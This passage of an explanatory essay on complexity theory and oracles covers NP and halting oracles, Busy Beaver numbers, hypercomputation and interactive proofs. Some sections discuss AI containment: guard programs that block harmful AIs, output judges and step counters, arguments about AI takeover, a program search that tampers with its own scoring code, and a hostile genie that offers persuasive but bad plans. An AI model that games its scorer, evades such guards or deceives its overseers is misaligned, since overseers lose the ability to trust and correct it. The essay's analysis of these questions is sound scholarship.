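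There is some mathematics behind this. In his 2011 essay Aaronson presents a theorem by Leslie Valiant about a learner that sees randomly chosen examples and looks for a rule that fits them all. If the true rule is one of H candidates, then

m = (1/ε) ln(H/δ)

examples are enough to make it very likely that any candidate which fits them will also predict most new cases. Here ε is the error rate that the learner will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the examples mislead it. Suppose the candidates are all the rules that fit into 1,000 bits, so that H is 2^1000. For 99% accuracy and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, about 71,000 examples are enough.

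The theorem does not help the learner find a rule that fits the data, which can be the hard part. For some natural tasks, such as inferring a language's grammar from examples of correct and incorrect sentences, a fast general method would also break widely used ciphers. An NP oracle would make the search fast, so the learner would need only enough data.

The data must also be of the right kind, because Valiant's theorem assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Aaronson compares this to a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems, and contrasts it with Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike any yet observed. Aaronson's own examples mostly fail this test. Stock markets change, especially once someone trades on a new prediction. Thirty-seven plays are also a tiny sample, and the smallest circuit that prints them might contain nothing that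 would help to write another. Instant search would make the oracle's owner extraordinarily good at finding patterns in plentiful, stable data, but still far from able to predict everything.

### Could anything in nature do this?

A quantum computer probably could not perform nondeterministic computation. Aaronson explains that, although popular accounts often describe it as trying every answer at once, measuring it reveals only one candidate, and a blind search can gain no more than the square-root saving that Sandberg noted. Any faster method would have to exploit some structure in the problem.

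Aaronson also tested the folklore that if two glass plates joined by pegs are dipped into soapy water, the film between them will settle into the shortest network connecting the pegs. Finding that network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. He used glass plates and pegs cut from copper rods. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more, it often formed a longer one, and sometimes it didn't connect all the pegs.

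After surveying many such proposals, Aaronson suggested that physicists might treat the difficulty of NP-complete problems as a principle of nature, much like the impossibility of perpetual motion machines. As a concrete version, he conjectured that no physical procedure can determine in general whether a network of 100 million points contains ten million that are all directly connected to one another, even given 10^80 seconds and allowed a one-in-three chance of error. A proof that P equals NP could refute this conjecture.

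### Facts that are not in the question

An NP oracle can use only the information in the question it is given. A commenter on Aaronson's post about genies asked whether encryption would be possible in a world where everyone had one. One method, the one-time pad, would still work. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. For every possible message of that length, some key would produce the same encrypted text. The oracle could find a key that yields "attack at dawn" and another that yields "retreat at ten", but nothing in the encrypted text would show which message was sent.

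The missing aircraft poses the same problem. The computer could search for a flight path that fits the satellite signals and the drifting debris, and it would find one. It could then search for another path that fits equally well but ends more than 100 kilometres away. If one exists, the data do not locate the wreck, and someone still has to search the seabed. The 60-day weather forecast has this problem too, because many slightly different states of the atmosphere fit the same morning's readings.

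### Planning against an opponent

Many plans depend on what someone else does. It is easy to check whether a chess player has a move that wins at once. Whether the player has a move that guarantees a win on the next turn is a different kind of question, because showing that such a move exists means accounting for every reply the opponent could make. If an opponent has 30 possible replies each turn, a complete plan for ten turns must cover 30^10 sequences of replies, or about 600 trillion.

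Theorists rank such questions in the polynomial hierarchy. At the first level, NP, the question is only whether something exists. At the second level, it is whether something exists that works against every possible response. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" adds a level. The search for a Goldbach counterexample below some limit belongs to the second level, because a counterexample is an even number that differs from the sum of every pair of primes.

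If the number of alternations can grow with the size of the problem, as it does in a long game, the question can be as hard as anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That much memory is enough for a game of limited length because the computer can examine one line of play at a time and then reuse the memory, though, as Aaronson remarks, it cannot reuse time. Hex, on boards of any size, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. So is chess on an enlarged board if there is a reasonable limit on the number of moves, and without that limit it is harder still.

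Even on the ordinary board, an NP oracle may not help much with perfect play, because a forced win in forty moves has no known short proof that the oracle could detect.

Nobody has proved that the levels of the hierarchy differ. If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy collapses into P. Aaronson notes that even the much larger gap between P and PSPACE is unproved, although theorists are very confident that it exists.

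A computer with an NP oracle can still attempt second-level questions. It queries the oracle for a plan, then for a response that defeats the plan, and then for a new plan that works against every response found so far. Each of these is an NP question. This sometimes produces a robust plan after a few rounds, but it can take exponentially many. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, another commenter on Aaronson's post, suggested something similar for public policy. After obtaining a plan to solve climate change, people could ask whether any argument would convince them it was a very bad idea.

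Aaronson considers an imaginary computer that would reach PSPACE directly by sending its output back in time to serve as its own input. Suppose the computer receives a number as a candidate solution, returns it unchanged if it solves the problem, and otherwise adds 1. The number that arrives from the future has to match the number the computer sends back, so if a solution exists, only a solution can appear. A more elaborate loop, which he credits to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, solves every problem in PSPACE.

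### Does hardness make superintelligence impossible or harmless?

Sceptics can use NP-hardness to make the argument that exponential problems limit AI more exact. Some think it makes superintelligence practically impossible to build. The essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes that finding a program with general intelligence is itself an intractable search. On this view, evolution succeeded only by extraordinary luck, which should not surprise us because we would not exist to notice if it had failed. Engineers would therefore have to copy the human brain and could improve only its easier parts. In Aaronson's 2011 essay, the mathematician Gil Kalai raises a related possibility, that an efficient program for human-level conversation exists but would take exponential resources to find.

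Complexity theory cannot rule this out, but it offers little support for it. Aaronson points out that theorists are far from being able to calculate whether four billion years was a reasonable time for a brain to evolve. The success of language models counts against the proposal, since companies gave them a wide range of abilities by training them on text, without first working out how the brain produces such abilities.

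Other sceptics accept that superintelligence could exist but expect it to make little difference. The writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as capable as its designers could build a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Doubling the effort multiplies the result by √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, appeals more generally to computational hardness, which he considers a more reliable guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence.

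In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reconstructs the full argument to attack it. The argument starts from the claim that, on hard problems, the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. The agent would therefore gain only slightly more from solving them and have little effect in the long run. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Gwern thinks nearly all of them are doubtful or false.

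NP-hardness concerns methods that give an exact answer in every case, including the worst. Real cases are often much easier. Gwern reports that computers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and that one planning program solved a satisfiability problem with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. But this success is uneven. Aaronson describes programs that can search for an exponential time for a way to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no two sharing, because they fail to detect that there are more pigeons than holes. Cryptographers also design their problems to be hard in nearly every case, so an AI can't count on getting a key that is easy to find.

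Approximate answers can also be very good. By 2007 a computer had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route. But for some problems, such as finding the largest fully connected group in a network, even a rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case.

Gwern also gives real cases of agents that changed the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency obtained secrets without breaking the ciphers by tapping private cables and by intercepting computers in the post to install bugs.

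The weakest premise is that a small advantage has small consequences. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with the program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Neither player can solve chess, but Komodo only has to play better than Carlsen. Gwern quotes Aaronson making the same point about robots taking over the world. They would need methods better than ours, but not perfect methods or a fast solution to every NP problem.

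Chess suits this argument because it involves no luck and the better player's small gains accumulate. Where chance matters more, or the loser can recover between rounds, an advantage may take much longer to affect the outcome. Even so, the effects of greater intelligence can be large despite diminishing returns. Gwern observes that humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and are surely not 113 times as intelligent, yet humans have remade the planet. As for Naam's calculation, an AI could always produce a successor as intelligent as itself by copying its own program, and it could buy more hardware if each further improvement required more computation.

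The objection is stronger against specific claims about what an AI could do. lazygraduatestudent, an online commenter who studies complexity theory, only partly agrees with Gwern. The commenter argues that many problems are hard in practice and have theoretical reasons to be hard, and that AI may never predict chaotic systems well. A scenario that depends on predicting one well deserves suspicion however intelligent the AI is. The commenter adds that an AI could kill everyone without solving such problems.

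## What would unlimited computing or a halting oracle add?

A computer with unlimited but finite speed could solve any problem with a known limit on the work involved, including perfect chess. A halting oracle could also settle questions without such a limit, such as Goldbach's conjecture. That would matter a great deal to mathematics but probably very little to medicine or engineering. Neither machine would supply facts about the world, and its owner would still have to specify exactly what to look for.

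### A computer of any finite speed

Suppose a laptop does its calculations in another universe. Its user enters a program and a whole number, which sets how many steps the program runs per second. The number can be arbitrarily large but must be finite. The laptop shows the result after one minute.

If the laptop's speed in operations per second were a hundred-digit number, it would try every 256-bit key in far less than a second. At a 130-digit speed, it could play out every line of chess that Shannon estimated. It could also answer any question in the polynomial hierarchy, because it would have time to test every plan against every possible response.

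The most powerful use of the laptop is probably to search for programs. The owner writes a set of tests, and the laptop runs all of the roughly 2^800,000,000 possible programs up to 100 megabytes long and returns a short, fast one that passes. The program has to be short because a long one might just be a table of the test answers, and fast because the owner will want to run it on an ordinary computer. A complete table of perfect moves for a video game like StarCraft would be useless outside the laptop because it would not fit in our universe. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, also relies on a search through all programs.

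The owner needs only the rules of Go to get a superb Go player, because the candidate programs can play one another. A fusion reactor design is much harder to specify, because the owner would first have to write a simulation of the physics as exact as the rules of Go. Otherwise, the search would find designs that work only in the simulation. The search would also exploit any flaw in the tests, for instance by returning a program that tampers with the code that scores it. It also carries an ethical risk, because nobody can rule out that some of the programs would simulate a suffering mind.

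The owner also has to limit how long the laptop runs each candidate program, because some programs never stop. A program that needs one step more than the limit counts as a failure.

### Why no program can decide halting

It would help if the laptop could tell in advance which programs will never stop. Turing gave a short proof that no program can do this in every case.

Suppose someone has written Checker, a program that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always correctly determines whether that program would halt on that input. It is then easy to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and uses Checker to find out whether P would halt if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Checker reports that P would halt, and stops otherwise.

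When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if Checker's answer is that it will halt, and halts if the answer is that it will loop. Checker is wrong either way, so no program can always answer correctly whether a program will halt. The proof does not depend on how fast Checker runs, so the laptop cannot run such a program either.

The theorem rules out a single method that determines, for every program, whether it halts. If a particular program does halt, anyone can still confirm this by running it until it stops.

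It is possible in principle to decide whether a program with a fixed amount of memory halts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself for ever, so it must either stop or start repeating within 2^M steps. The laptop could wait that long, so it could decide halting for any computer people will ever build. It fails only with programs whose memory can keep growing, and many mathematical questions are about such programs.

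### Oracle machines and the Goldbach program

In 1939 Turing described a machine that could consult an oracle. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Hypercomputation* that the oracle holds a fixed set of whole numbers, and the machine can check whether any given number is in the set. To check the number 7, it writes a special mark on two squares of its tape with seven squares between them and enters a "call" state. It then enters one of two other states, depending on the answer. If every combination of a program and an input has its own number, and the set contains the numbers of those that halt, the machine has a halting oracle.

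A single question to this oracle would settle Goldbach's conjecture. The question is whether the following program ever stops:

1. Start with n = 4.
2. Look for two prime numbers that add up to n.
3. If there are none, stop.
4. Otherwise, add 2 to n and return to step 2.

The program stops only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, so it halts if the conjecture is false and runs for ever if it is true. The unlimited laptop could check every even number up to one with a billion digits, but the conjecture would still be open if it found no exception. A halting oracle is the first device discussed that is guaranteed to settle it.

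The oracle's answer would not include a proof, so mathematicians might learn that the conjecture was true without learning why. They could then ask the oracle about a second program, which lists every possible proof from the standard axioms and stops if it finds a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. This is Gödel's question about proofs, but without his limit on their length.

The oracle might reveal that the conjecture is true but has no proof. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, provided a machine can list the axioms. This also follows from the halting problem. If such a set could prove every truth about which programs halt, a computer could decide whether any given program halts by listing proofs until it found one that settled the question. No computer can do this for every program, so some programs run for ever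 but the axioms can't prove that they do.

### Questions that need a higher oracle

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving the number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1.

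The Goldbach program can check any even number in a limited time, but a program looking for a Collatz counterexample could get stuck on a single starting number. If that number never reaches 1, its sequence might keep climbing for ever, and the program would never finish checking it. In the comments on his post about genies, Aaronson made the similar point that even someone who had a Collatz counterexample might need an inordinately long time to verify it.

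A halting oracle can check one starting number at a time, since whether the Collatz sequence from 27 ever reaches 1 is a halting question. A program with access to the oracle could check the numbers in order and stop at the first whose sequence never reaches 1. But whether that program ever stops is a halting question about a program that itself uses a halting oracle, and only a level-2 oracle answers such questions.

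A level-1 oracle could still settle the Collatz conjecture if it has a proof or disproof, by detecting which exists. Mathematicians might also find a simpler version of the question. But Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon proved in 2007 that the general problem for a broad family of similar games belongs to the second level.

Turing's argument applies at every level. If Checker were a program that used a level-1 oracle, Contrary could use the same oracle and make Checker fail in the same way. So no oracle can solve the halting problem for machines that use it. Logicians call this series of levels the arithmetical hierarchy.

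| What decides it | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary program | A check with a known limit | Is this number prime? |
| A level-1 halting oracle | "There is an x" or "for every x" | Is Goldbach's conjecture true? |
| A level-2 halting oracle | "For every x there is a y" | Does this program halt on every input? |
| A level-3 halting oracle | "There is an x such that for every y there is a z" | Does this program halt on all but finitely many inputs? |

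The polynomial hierarchy has the same structure but limits the size of everything involved. In the arithmetical hierarchy, however, the halting argument proves that the levels differ.

Ord also describes imaginary machines that could decide every statement of arithmetic. They would not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the theorem applies only to proof systems that an ordinary machine could carry out. But even these machines could not solve their own halting problem.

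### Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó found a way to measure how far the halting problem lies beyond ordinary computing. He considered Turing machines that have two symbols and n states and start with a blank tape. Some of these machines run forever, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before halting. Mathematicians call the values of S(n), and a related count of the symbols left on the tape, Busy Beaver numbers.

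The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out that another of the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines ran longer before halting. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that S(5) is 47,176,870, and a program called Coq checked the proof.

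The sixth value is vastly larger. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen tens, meaning 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on. By 2025 the lower bound had risen to a tower of twos whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. The exact number may remain unknown for a long time. One six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, follows a sequence that starts at 8 and grows by half at each step, rounding down. It halts only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This looks very unlikely, but proving that it never happens seems about as hard as proving the Collatz conjecture.

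Anyone who knew S(n), or any larger number, could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps. If it had not stopped by then, it never would. Therefore no program can calculate an upper limit on S(n) for every n, and S(n) eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

The unlimited laptop therefore needs only one number, S(n), to match a halting oracle on machines with n states. A programmer has published a 27-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the laptop's owner knew S(27), the laptop could run this machine for that many steps and settle the conjecture. The owner has no way to work out S(27), and couldn't enter it anyway, because even S(6) has far too many digits to write down in our universe.

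If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they cannot determine the Busy Beaver number for large enough n. Programmers have built a machine with fewer than 750 states that halts only if those axioms contradict one another. By another theorem of Gödel's, the axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent. They therefore cannot prove that this machine runs for ever, or determine the Busy Beaver number for machines of its size.

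### Omega, a compressed list of answers

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a single number that contains the answers to all halting questions. Imagine choosing a program by tossing a coin for each bit until the bits form a complete program. Chaitin's Omega is the probability that the resulting program halts:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p in bits) over every program p that halts

For instance, a ten-bit program contributes 2^−10 if it halts and nothing if it doesn't. For the sum to make sense, no complete program can be the beginning of another. The choice of programming language changes the sum's value but not its important properties.

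With the first N bits of Omega, we could determine whether any program of up to N bits halts. Suppose Omega begins 0.101 in binary, so it lies between 0.625 and 0.75. If we run all programs in parallel and add each one's contribution when it halts, the total eventually reaches 0.625. If a program of three bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.75, which is more than Omega. So any program of that length still running at that point will never halt.

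About 400 bits of Omega would be enough to settle Goldbach's conjecture, if Omega is defined for a language that stores each machine as its table plus a few bits to mark where it ends. The table for the 27-state machine has 54 entries of about seven bits each, or about 378 bits in total. The same 400 bits would also settle every other conjecture that a program of that size can test.

Extracting the answers would take an extremely long time, because the total gets close to Omega only as the longest-running programs halt. Someone with the 400 bits and an ordinary computer would therefore learn almost nothing. With the unlimited laptop, they would again have difficulty choosing a high enough finite speed, though one exists.

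A halting oracle could supply Omega bit by bit, since whether the total ever passes a given value is a halting question. Ord reports Chaitin's result that, without an oracle, a set of axioms containing n bits of information can determine no more than about n bits of Omega.

### Could a halting oracle cure cancer?

For Aaronson's question about cancer, someone with a halting oracle could write a program that simulates five years of a patient's response to every possible drug and halts if one works. Chemists often estimate that there are about 10^60 molecules of a suitable size. The oracle could determine whether any of them works in the simulation, and about 200 more questions would identify one that does.

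The unlimited laptop could do this too. A simulated trial runs for a fixed number of steps, so its result doesn't depend on what happens after an infinite time. The same is true of almost anything an engineer or a doctor would want to know. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the two devices are equivalent for practical purposes, although the halting oracle can prove far more mathematics.

With either device, the hard part is writing the simulation. The laws that govern atoms in the body are well known, and unlimited computing would remove the main obstacle to applying them exactly. But the owner would also need a detailed description of the patient's cells, including the tumour's mutations, which differ from patient to patient. The program must also define success. If it stops whenever the tumour has disappeared, it will also stop for a poison that destroys the tumour and kills the patient.

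The owner could instead supply data and let the oracle find the model. As Ord notes, finding the shortest program that produces a given string of data is equivalent to solving the halting problem. A halting oracle could therefore find the most compact explanation of every clinical trial on record, however long that explanation takes to run. An NP oracle can do this only for explanations that run quickly. Predictions about drugs unlike any in the records would still be guesses, and the oracle could not replace experiments that nobody has done.

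Aaronson also asked about global warming. Given a good simulation of the relevant chemistry, the oracle could search for cheaper solar cells, better batteries or a material that removes carbon dioxide from the air. It would be far less useful for predicting whether governments would adopt a carbon tax, because nobody can write down the laws of politics. The owner would also have to decide how much cooling is worth the cost, and who should pay.

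Of the remaining test questions, a halting oracle would find the secret key at once, since it can do everything an NP oracle can. It would add nothing to the search for Flight 370 or the 60-day weather forecast unless someone supplied better measurements.

### Could physics permit such a machine?

Ord's 2002 survey covers ten designs for machines that can compute more than a Turing machine. Ord argues that the halting theorem limits only Turing machines, and that whether anything stronger can exist is a question for physics.

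Some designs perform infinitely many steps in a finite time. An accelerated Turing machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, so it finishes all of them within two seconds. If it runs a program and changes a particular square on its tape only if the program halts, that square shows after two seconds whether the program halts. But the machine's parts would eventually have to move faster than light, or else shrink without limit, which conflicts with quantum mechanics.

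General relativity offers a stranger way to do this. In some solutions to its equations, a computer can run for ever while an observer reaches, in a finite time, a point from which the computer's whole infinite history lies in the past. The computer sends a signal if its program halts, so an observer who has received no signal by that point knows that the program runs for ever. *can somebody explain this to me*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, notes that this scheme needs no infinitely precise measurements. Ord says that Gábor Etesi and István Németi think a rotating, electrically charged black hole might provide the right conditions.

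The observer would have to fall into the black hole, so nobody outside would learn the answer. The computer would also need unlimited memory and have to run without a fault for an infinite time. Many physicists expect that incoming radiation would destroy the region the observer must cross. Aaronson's doubts about solving NP-complete problems with exotic computers apply even more strongly here, since a halting oracle would solve those problems easily.

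Other proposals rely on finding an uncomputable number in nature. If a rod's length encoded the answers to the halting problem, increasingly precise measurements would reveal them. But Ord points out that quantum mechanics seems to forbid measurements finer than about 10^-35 metres. Radioactive decay produces sequences that almost certainly no program could generate, but they are random, so they don't help answer any particular question.

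The logician Martin Davis, whom *Practical Intractability* (2012) identifies as the best-known critic of the field, wrote an article titled *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*. He objected that many of these machines produce uncomputable answers only because their designers put uncomputable information into them. This seems right about the rod, but not about the black hole, where the computer is an ordinary one. Davis did not claim to have ruled the idea out. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (2004), Ord quotes him recalling that he had asked in 1958 how anyone could exclude the possibility of one day finding such a device.

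Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives a reason to doubt that anything in nature can compute more than a Turing machine. If quantum mechanics underlies everything in the universe, a quantum computer can simulate any physical process, and an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer, although it may take exponentially longer. The argument is persuasive for ordinary matter but less secure for black holes, because physicists do not yet have an accepted quantum theory of gravity.

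The evidence favours the view that no halting oracle can be built, though a proof that one is impossible may be too much to ask. *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* quotes the logician Philip Welch, who compared such proofs to "proofs that fairies are logically impossible". Anyone who claimed to have a halting oracle would also face the problem of showing that its answers were correct.

### Is containing a superintelligence incomputable?

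In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee control over a superintelligent AI. They imagine a guard program that examines an AI and its input, lets the AI run if it would do no harm, and blocks it otherwise. To do this, the guard must determine whether any given program will harm people.

Their proof assumes that such a guard exists and uses it to solve the halting problem. For any program T, sealed off from the world, and any input, they construct a new program that runs T on that input and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T halts, so a guard that could always predict harm would reveal whether T halts, for every T, which Turing proved impossible. A superintelligence could run any program that a Turing machine can, so they conclude that containing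 it is incomputable.

The proof is valid, but it shows only that no guard can be right about every program, which is much less than the conclusion suggests. A guard could still block every harmful program if it also blocked some harmless ones. For example, it could block any program that arrives without a proof of safety. Little would be lost if it blocked many of the programs in Alfonseca and colleagues' construction, including some that would never reach their harmful action.

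The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A program that adds two numbers and stops is easy to analyse, even though it belongs to the same class as programs that nobody can analyse. Engineers could design an AI so that its safety can be proved, much as they already do with the software that controls trains.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say such proofs work only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. It would need this freedom to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. But a general language can also express simple programs, so using one does not make a program impossible to analyse. Their stronger point is that a useful superintelligence might be too complicated for anyone to prove safe. That may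 well be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the halting problem does not establish.

The containment paper's own example now also counts against its argument. To show how hard containment would be, the paper compared it to recognising Busy Beavers, and reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. The 2024 proof settled all of them. No general method exists for recognising Busy Beavers either, but people found arguments that worked for those particular machines.

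Fox accepts that certainty about an AI's behaviour would require a mathematical proof, but disputes a broader claim that Alfonseca and colleagues base on Rice's theorem. Under the theorem, no program can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what that program computes. Alfonseca and colleagues take this to cover traits such as being harmful or superintelligent. Fox argues that the theorem does not in general apply to such traits, so it does not follow that they are all undecidable.

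Melo and colleagues agree that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, that is, whether its outputs always satisfy a given standard. They conclude that engineers should assemble AI systems from parts with proven properties. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations for each input, so it always finishes. A second program can then judge its output and replace anything unacceptable with a safe default. An AI agent that runs the network repeatedly might never stop, but a counter can stop it after a set number of rounds.

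This guarantees only that the outputs meet the judging program's standard. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty in practice is writing that program. It would have to recognise a harmful blueprint or a manipulative sentence, and nobody knows how to define these exactly.

A halting oracle would not remove this difficulty. In Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, harm is an explicit instruction, so whether a program ever reaches it is an ordinary halting question that a level-1 oracle could answer. But in the real world, the oracle's owner would first have to describe everything that counts as harm and supply a model of the people and places the AI might affect.

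## How could anyone check the answers?

An oracle's answers are correct by definition. Someone who met a real genie, or bought a device from a stranger, would have no such guarantee and would have to decide which answers to believe. Complexity theorists have worked out how much a person with an ordinary computer can verify when the other party is vastly more powerful and may be lying. For exact mathematical questions, the person can verify a surprising amount. But no amount of testing could confirm that a device was a halting oracle.

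### Answers that come with evidence

Aaronson is most interested in a genie that people don't have to trust. He calls it an NP genie in the human sense, because it can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince any competent person who examined it. Each answer must fit into 1,000 characters of plain English. The genie could, for example, reveal where Flight 370 lies, say where to dig for intact dinosaur DNA, or outline a solution to P versus NP that experts could complete.

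Mathematics suits this genie best because a finished proof can be checked mechanically. Other evidence is harder to judge. Aaronson's list includes the location of the Ark of the Covenant, and the commenter Ernest Davis asked how anyone who dug it up would know what it was.

A "no" is also hard to use. A commenter called Malcolm pointed out that it comes with no evidence. Aaronson replied that it still reveals that no evidence exists, which people might never learn otherwise. This is true of a genie that always follows the rules, but the owner of a less reliable one could not tell an honest "no" from a lie.

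Noah Stephens-Davidowitz raised the more serious problem that people are poor judges of evidence. If they ask for a plan that humanity will expect to stop climate change, the genie only has to find one that sounds good. He thought the same problem would affect the design of a fusion power plant, and suspected that a hostile genie would be far more likely to produce a dystopia than a utopia. Another commenter said he had always wanted to ask such a genie what he would have to say to convince a given person of a given claim. The genie could answer this even if the claim were false.

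Lou Scheffer doubted that the genie would advance science by more than about 50 years, because checking a discovery often takes much of the technology needed to make it. Someone who asked in 1900 how living things store hereditary information could have received a description of DNA's double helix, discovered in 1953, but couldn't have confirmed it without X-ray crystallography, which began in 1912. Scheffer concluded that the genie would be most useful where the search is enormous but the tools are simple, such as in archaeology, where people have shovels but don't know where to dig.

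His estimate may be too low, since the owner could ask for the tools first. Physicists already had X-rays in 1900, so the genie could have explained crystallography and then DNA. But some answers would still be out of reach. Scheffer imagined Archimedes asking how to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. This is impossible, but the proof relies on mathematics that Archimedes did not have. A "no" from the genie might therefore mean only that the questioner would not understand the evidence.

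A genie could at least demonstrate its power. A commenter called b_jonas suggested asking it for a text that three standard cryptographic functions all turn into a string of zeros. Anyone could check such a text, but no known method could find one. If the genie produced one, that would be a good reason to take its hints about P versus NP seriously, though it would not prove them.

### Questioning a prover

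Theorists call the powerful party the prover and the party that decides whether to believe it the verifier. A method of proof must allow some prover to convince the verifier of any true claim, while leaving every prover only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. The verifier must finish in polynomial time, but the prover has unlimited computing power.

A verifier can confirm any "yes" answer to an NP problem by reading a written proof. In the 1980s theorists found that a verifier can learn much more by asking unpredictable questions. *MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a proof that two networks are different.

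Two networks count as the same if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles are different, although each has six points, six lines and two lines at every point. For large networks the difference can be very hard to see, and nobody knows a short written proof that would always establish it. But the verifier can test a prover who claims to know that two networks are different:

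1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels on its points and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which network it came from.

If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so any prover is right exactly half the time. A false claim therefore has a one in two chance of passing one round, about one in a million of passing 20, and about one in 10^30 of passing 100.

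Questioning of this general kind can verify any answer, "yes" or "no", to a problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. For example, the host from the section on instant search could verify that no seating plan would keep every pair of feuding guests apart. To verify a "no" like this, the known methods need a prover that can count solutions, which an NP oracle probably can't do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* noted that aliens who had solved chess could convince us they had without showing us the solution.

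### Cross-examining two provers

A verifier who can question two provers separately can check even more. Suppose everyone in a town has the same number of feuds, and two provers claim to know how to divide the town into two groups so that at least 90% of feuding pairs are split up. The verifier picks a feuding pair at random and asks each prover which group one member of the pair belongs to, choosing the member at random for each prover. The provers must name the same group if the verifier asked them both about the same person, and different groups otherwise.

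Provers who have such a division can pass at least 95% of the time. Ji and colleagues show that if every division splits at most 60% of the pairs, no strategy passes more than 90% of the time. The verifier can tell the two cases apart by running enough rounds. Each prover gives only a one-word answer per round, and the verifier never has to read the full division. A verifier can use two isolated provers to check claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long.

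The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they must not communicate once the questions begin, or they could adjust their answers to match. A verifier could prevent communication by placing them far apart and requiring answers before light could travel between them.

Quantum physics complicates matters because provers who cannot communicate may still share entangled particles, whose measurements are correlated in ways that no prearranged strategy can reproduce. In one game, two players each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. To win, their replies must differ if both received a 1 and match otherwise. Entanglement raises their best possible win rate from 75% to about 85%.

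Entanglement can help liars, but it also allows honest provers to pass harder tests. Ji and colleagues proved that a verifier with two entangled provers can confirm that a program halts, however long it runs. They convert any program into a game that the provers can win every time if the program halts, and at most half the time if it doesn't. They start with a game that checks whether the program halts within n steps. A compression procedure turns this into a game that checks 2ⁿ steps without a matching increase in the verifier's work. A further argument has the same effect as repeating the compression endlessly.

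The result, MIP\* = RE, covers only "yes" answers to the question of whether a program halts. RE is the class of problems in which an ordinary program can eventually confirm every "yes", though perhaps not every "no". The provers could therefore convince someone that the Goldbach program halts, which would refute the conjecture, but not that it runs for ever.

*MIPco = coRE* (Lin, 2025) uses a different mathematical model of entanglement and obtains the opposite result, that provers can convince a verifier that a program never halts. In the model that Ji and colleagues used, each prover measures a separate part of the shared system. In Lin's, both measure the same system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference.

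The two models make identical predictions for finite systems, so Lin's provers might need an infinite system. An experiment could in theory show which model describes our universe, but Lin notes that the known game for testing this has around 10^20 possible questions and answers.

| Method | What the verifier can confirm | What the verifier must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a written proof | "Yes" answers in NP | The verifier's own checking is reliable |
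| Questioning one prover | Both answers in PSPACE | The prover cannot predict the random questions; a tiny chance of error is acceptable |
| Questioning two isolated provers | "Yes" answers with exponentially long proofs | The same, and the provers cannot communicate or share entanglement unless the test allows for it |
| Questioning two entangled provers (Ji and colleagues) | That a program halts | The same isolation; the provers measure separate parts of a shared system, which may have to be enormous |
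| Questioning two entangled provers (Lin) | That a program never halts | The same isolation; a winning strategy may need an infinite shared system |

None of these methods assumes that the provers are honest, but they all require a question in exact mathematical form, which excludes most of the questions on Aaronson's list.

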